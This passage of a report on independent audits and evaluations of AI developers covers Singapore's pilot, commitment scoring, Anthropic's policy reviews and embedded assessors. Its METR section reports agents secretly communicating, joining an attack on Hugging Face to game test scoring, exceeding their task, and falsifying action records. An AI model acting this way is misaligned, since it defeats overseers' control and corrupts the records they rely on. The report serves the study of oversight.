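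### Singapore's pairing of companies and testers

Singapore ran a larger trial, also with ordinary products. In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, began the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired 17 organisations that used generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisers published the lessons that May.

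The participants found that deciding what to test took considerable work, because the important risks depended on how each organisation used its application. They could not assume that suitable test data existed. They learned more when they examined an application's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. Many used AI models to grade the results, and the organisers advised doing so with skill and caution.

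The pilot showed that outside testers can work on live commercial products in several industries. Because each pair of tester and application had different risks and tests, readers could not rank the 17 applications or conclude that any met a common standard. The testing was technical and covered applications built on models, not the decisions of the companies that trained those models.

### Scoring the 2023 promises from public evidence

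Another way to check developers is to compare their promises with what they disclose. In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and information-sharing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scores the 16 companies that had signed by 2024 against a detailed rubric for the eight commitments.

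OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero could mean that a company had poor security, or that it had good security and published nothing about it. The researchers had only public evidence, so they could not tell which. An auditor with access could tell without making the details public, which is the study's best argument for attestation.

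### Reviews of Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic went further than most developers when it promised, in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to have an outsider review its compliance about once a year. The policy included some criteria for the review, such as test deadlines and rules about who approves decisions. It also named an executive responsible for the policy. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic 75% for documenting such a role, while the median for the twelve companies they studied was 0%.

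The review covered only procedure. A reviewer with that scope could compare two dates and find a lapse like the one Anthropic disclosed in October 2024, when it reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and judged that the delay posed minimal risk. The reviewer would have no mandate to say whether the tests were hard enough to reveal a dangerous capability.

Such a review could become an attestation if the reviewer followed an assurance standard and signed a conclusion. Readers would also need to know which version of the policy the reviewer used, how many deviations there were and whether the assurance was reasonable or limited. Without these details, "an outside party reviewed our compliance" could mean anything from several months of testing to a week of reading documents.

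In October 2025, METR reviewed the reasoning in Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work or safety research. METR broadly agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. Unlike the procedural reviews, this one assessed the substance of a safety judgement. However, it was still an expert's opinion, without agreed criteria for how strong the argument had to be.

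Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, moved Anthropic closer to this second approach. It is built around *risk reports*, in which Anthropic assesses the risks, and a published roadmap of planned safety work. An outside expert can challenge the reasoning in a risk report, as METR did with the pilot.

The new version also made one important promise harder to check. Under the earlier policy, a reviewer who found that Anthropic had continued development without the required safeguards would have recorded a serious deviation. Under version 3.0, Anthropic need not pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The reviewer would first have to judge how far ahead Anthropic was, which depends partly on information that other companies keep secret. Stelling and colleagues note that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell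 whether a developer has sensibly adapted its framework or weakened it.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The most detailed outside account of a safety failure at a frontier developer came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Soon after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role, METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to ask what "motives" drove the agents and how training had produced those motives.

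On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on an investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms with unusual openness. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They had planned only two days, but OpenAI invited them back when they raised questions about gaps in the data.

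METR took no payment. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence, and estimated that it used about $400,000 worth. (That is as much as a whole assessment might cost at the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels.)

OpenAI gave the team more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The team also talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the unreleased model that was mainly involved, and OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to that model too.

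The investigation covered seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. The two sides excluded from the scope the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repairs.

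METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring software worked so that they could fool it. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. The agents also researched how to falsify records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts.

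#### How far the evidence supports the findings

The team's first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion. Such a search would tend to miss agents that had behaved well, so the set was a poor basis for estimating their number. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for any agent that had used the message board.

METR then checked whether this set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to a transcript. It estimated from this that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. Ashdown's auditor used the same reasoning to check the register of test runs against the cloud provider's records. But both of METR's sources came from OpenAI, and agents had gained administrator rights over the message system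 the day before OpenAI copied the messages. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.

A greater weakness was that the team could not read most of the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of *tokens*, the word fragments a model processes, so the team relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Sol was one of the models whose agents had used the board. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, which METR feared would make their behaviour look better than it was. The team checked samples by hand, but acknowledged it would probably not have noticed every error or deliberate deception.

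OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public one to 30. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also changed some of the emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

METR acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and said this had affected some of its judgement calls about drafting and redactions. It stood by its substantive conclusions. NPR reports that METR also disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gave it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. It works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

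METR investigated one incident and did not measure OpenAI's practices against criteria or give a conclusion on its controls. Even so, an auditor could use the findings, which would be more than enough, to conclude that the isolation between agents had failed during those days. The findings do not establish how often it failed at other times, because METR and OpenAI had left out the question of whether the incident was part of a pattern. That question has since become a legal one. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

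### Accenture's evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator could notice a problem as it develops, while an investigator who arrives after an incident has to reconstruct what happened. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same.

Six days later, Anthropic chose Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, including the chance to watch models during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to staff. The evaluators are to attack models and safeguards, assess alignment and verify whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Verifying commitments is close to auditing, while the other tasks are evaluation.

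In its announcement, Anthropic promised access for embedded evaluators but acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what they should see or how they should report their findings. The announcement therefore lacked the agreed criteria that an attestation needs.

Anthropic pays Accenture a fee and does other business with it, which raises doubts about Accenture's independence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent, and that money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent".

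According to The Straits Times, Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own funds. This would avoid the problem of the fee, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, consider METR too close to people who work at Anthropic or have invested in it. METR replies that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it.

Several evaluators with different weaknesses might be more credible than one. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that the Accenture deal is not exclusive and Anthropic promised to announce others within weeks. An Accenture team with strong commercial ties to Anthropic and a METR team with close professional ones would probably have different reasons to be lenient.

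### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access to staff is valuable only if they can speak freely. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the Wall Street Journal's original report, in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that an investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

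The former employees dispute this. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation, wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when, and gave him nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Wang says the dismissals signal to remaining staff that they could be dismissed too if they raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

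OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It described a "significant breach of trust" and, according to Mowshowitz, said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three former employees asked the company to keep working with outside researchers and preserve people's ability to monitor its models. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators.

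Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence and the former employees say they have not seen specific accusations. A company needs to punish real leaks, including leaks to an evaluator who has no right to the material. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who do not know what they are allowed to share may stop volunteering information that an auditor would not think to request.

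A written rule could help both sides. The audit contract could list the subjects staff may discuss with the auditor and forbid retaliation for discussing them. It could also require the company to give written reasons to someone outside the management line before disciplining an employee over contact with the auditor.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. It did not end the relationship. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four embedded assessors, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. ITPro describes their tasks:

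| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could work covertly against their developers' intentions, and whether the safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after initial training |

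OpenAI says that assessors may receive model versions saved during training, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. This is much more access than a conventional pre-release test involves. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice for such tests, whereas Apollo's work is to last four months.

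The four tasks also differ considerably. Apollo's comes closest to attestation because it will judge four stated claims about covert behaviour, though readers would still need to know how strong a test must be to support each claim. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish its findings.

Critics say the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, praises OpenAI's choice of assessors and the value of their investigations, but argues that the company has at most met its weaker commitments under the White House Accord.

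Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that each assessor had a very narrow scope, that only two seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

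After the October dismissals, people on an approved list would at least know that they may talk, but the list would probably deter others from talking. In the earlier example of Ashdown's unmonitored cluster, the list might include the manager who recorded the gap as routine maintenance but not the engineer who noticed it. Internal messages could reveal their disagreement, so the lack of access to Slack is a real loss for anyone assessing governance. It matters less to Transluce, which can look for gaps in a set of tests by studying the tests and their results.

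OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask the company for a statement about something they have learned informally. OpenAI's protocols have a heading for "attestation" alongside employee discussions, and the term may refer to these statements. If so, OpenAI is using it in almost the opposite of its accounting sense, because the statement would be the company's own claim.

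The protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication, all of which the White House Accord leaves open. The protocols' value will depend on how OpenAI applies them when an assessor wants to publish something damaging. The assessors had not yet reported at the time of the announcement.

### What each trial tested

For the two embedded programmes, the table gives the work that the companies have announced.

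| Trial | Kind of check | What it tested | What it left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype by Kim and colleagues | Research trial of a method | Whether interviews reveal problems in how teams build AI systems | The systems' data and performance; frontier models; whether the advice helps |
| Singapore's pilot | Technical testing | Risks that each organisation and its tester chose, in 17 applications | Compliance with a common standard; how developers train and release models |
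| Scores on the 2023 commitments | Review of public evidence | What 16 companies disclosed about eight promises | Practices that the companies kept private |
| Procedural reviews of Anthropic's policy | Compliance review | Whether Anthropic followed its own procedures | Whether the procedures and danger thresholds were good enough |
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report | Expert review | The reasoning behind one risk assessment | Whether the company's controls operated throughout a period |
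| METR's investigation at OpenAI | Incident investigation | What agents did, and why, in one attack | OpenAI's safeguards, its repairs and other incidents |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Embedded evaluation | Models, safeguards and whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments | Depends on criteria and reporting rules not yet settled in September 2026 |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Embedded evaluation | Covert behaviour, training, monitoring and the company's own alignment tests | The company as a whole, including most internal communication |
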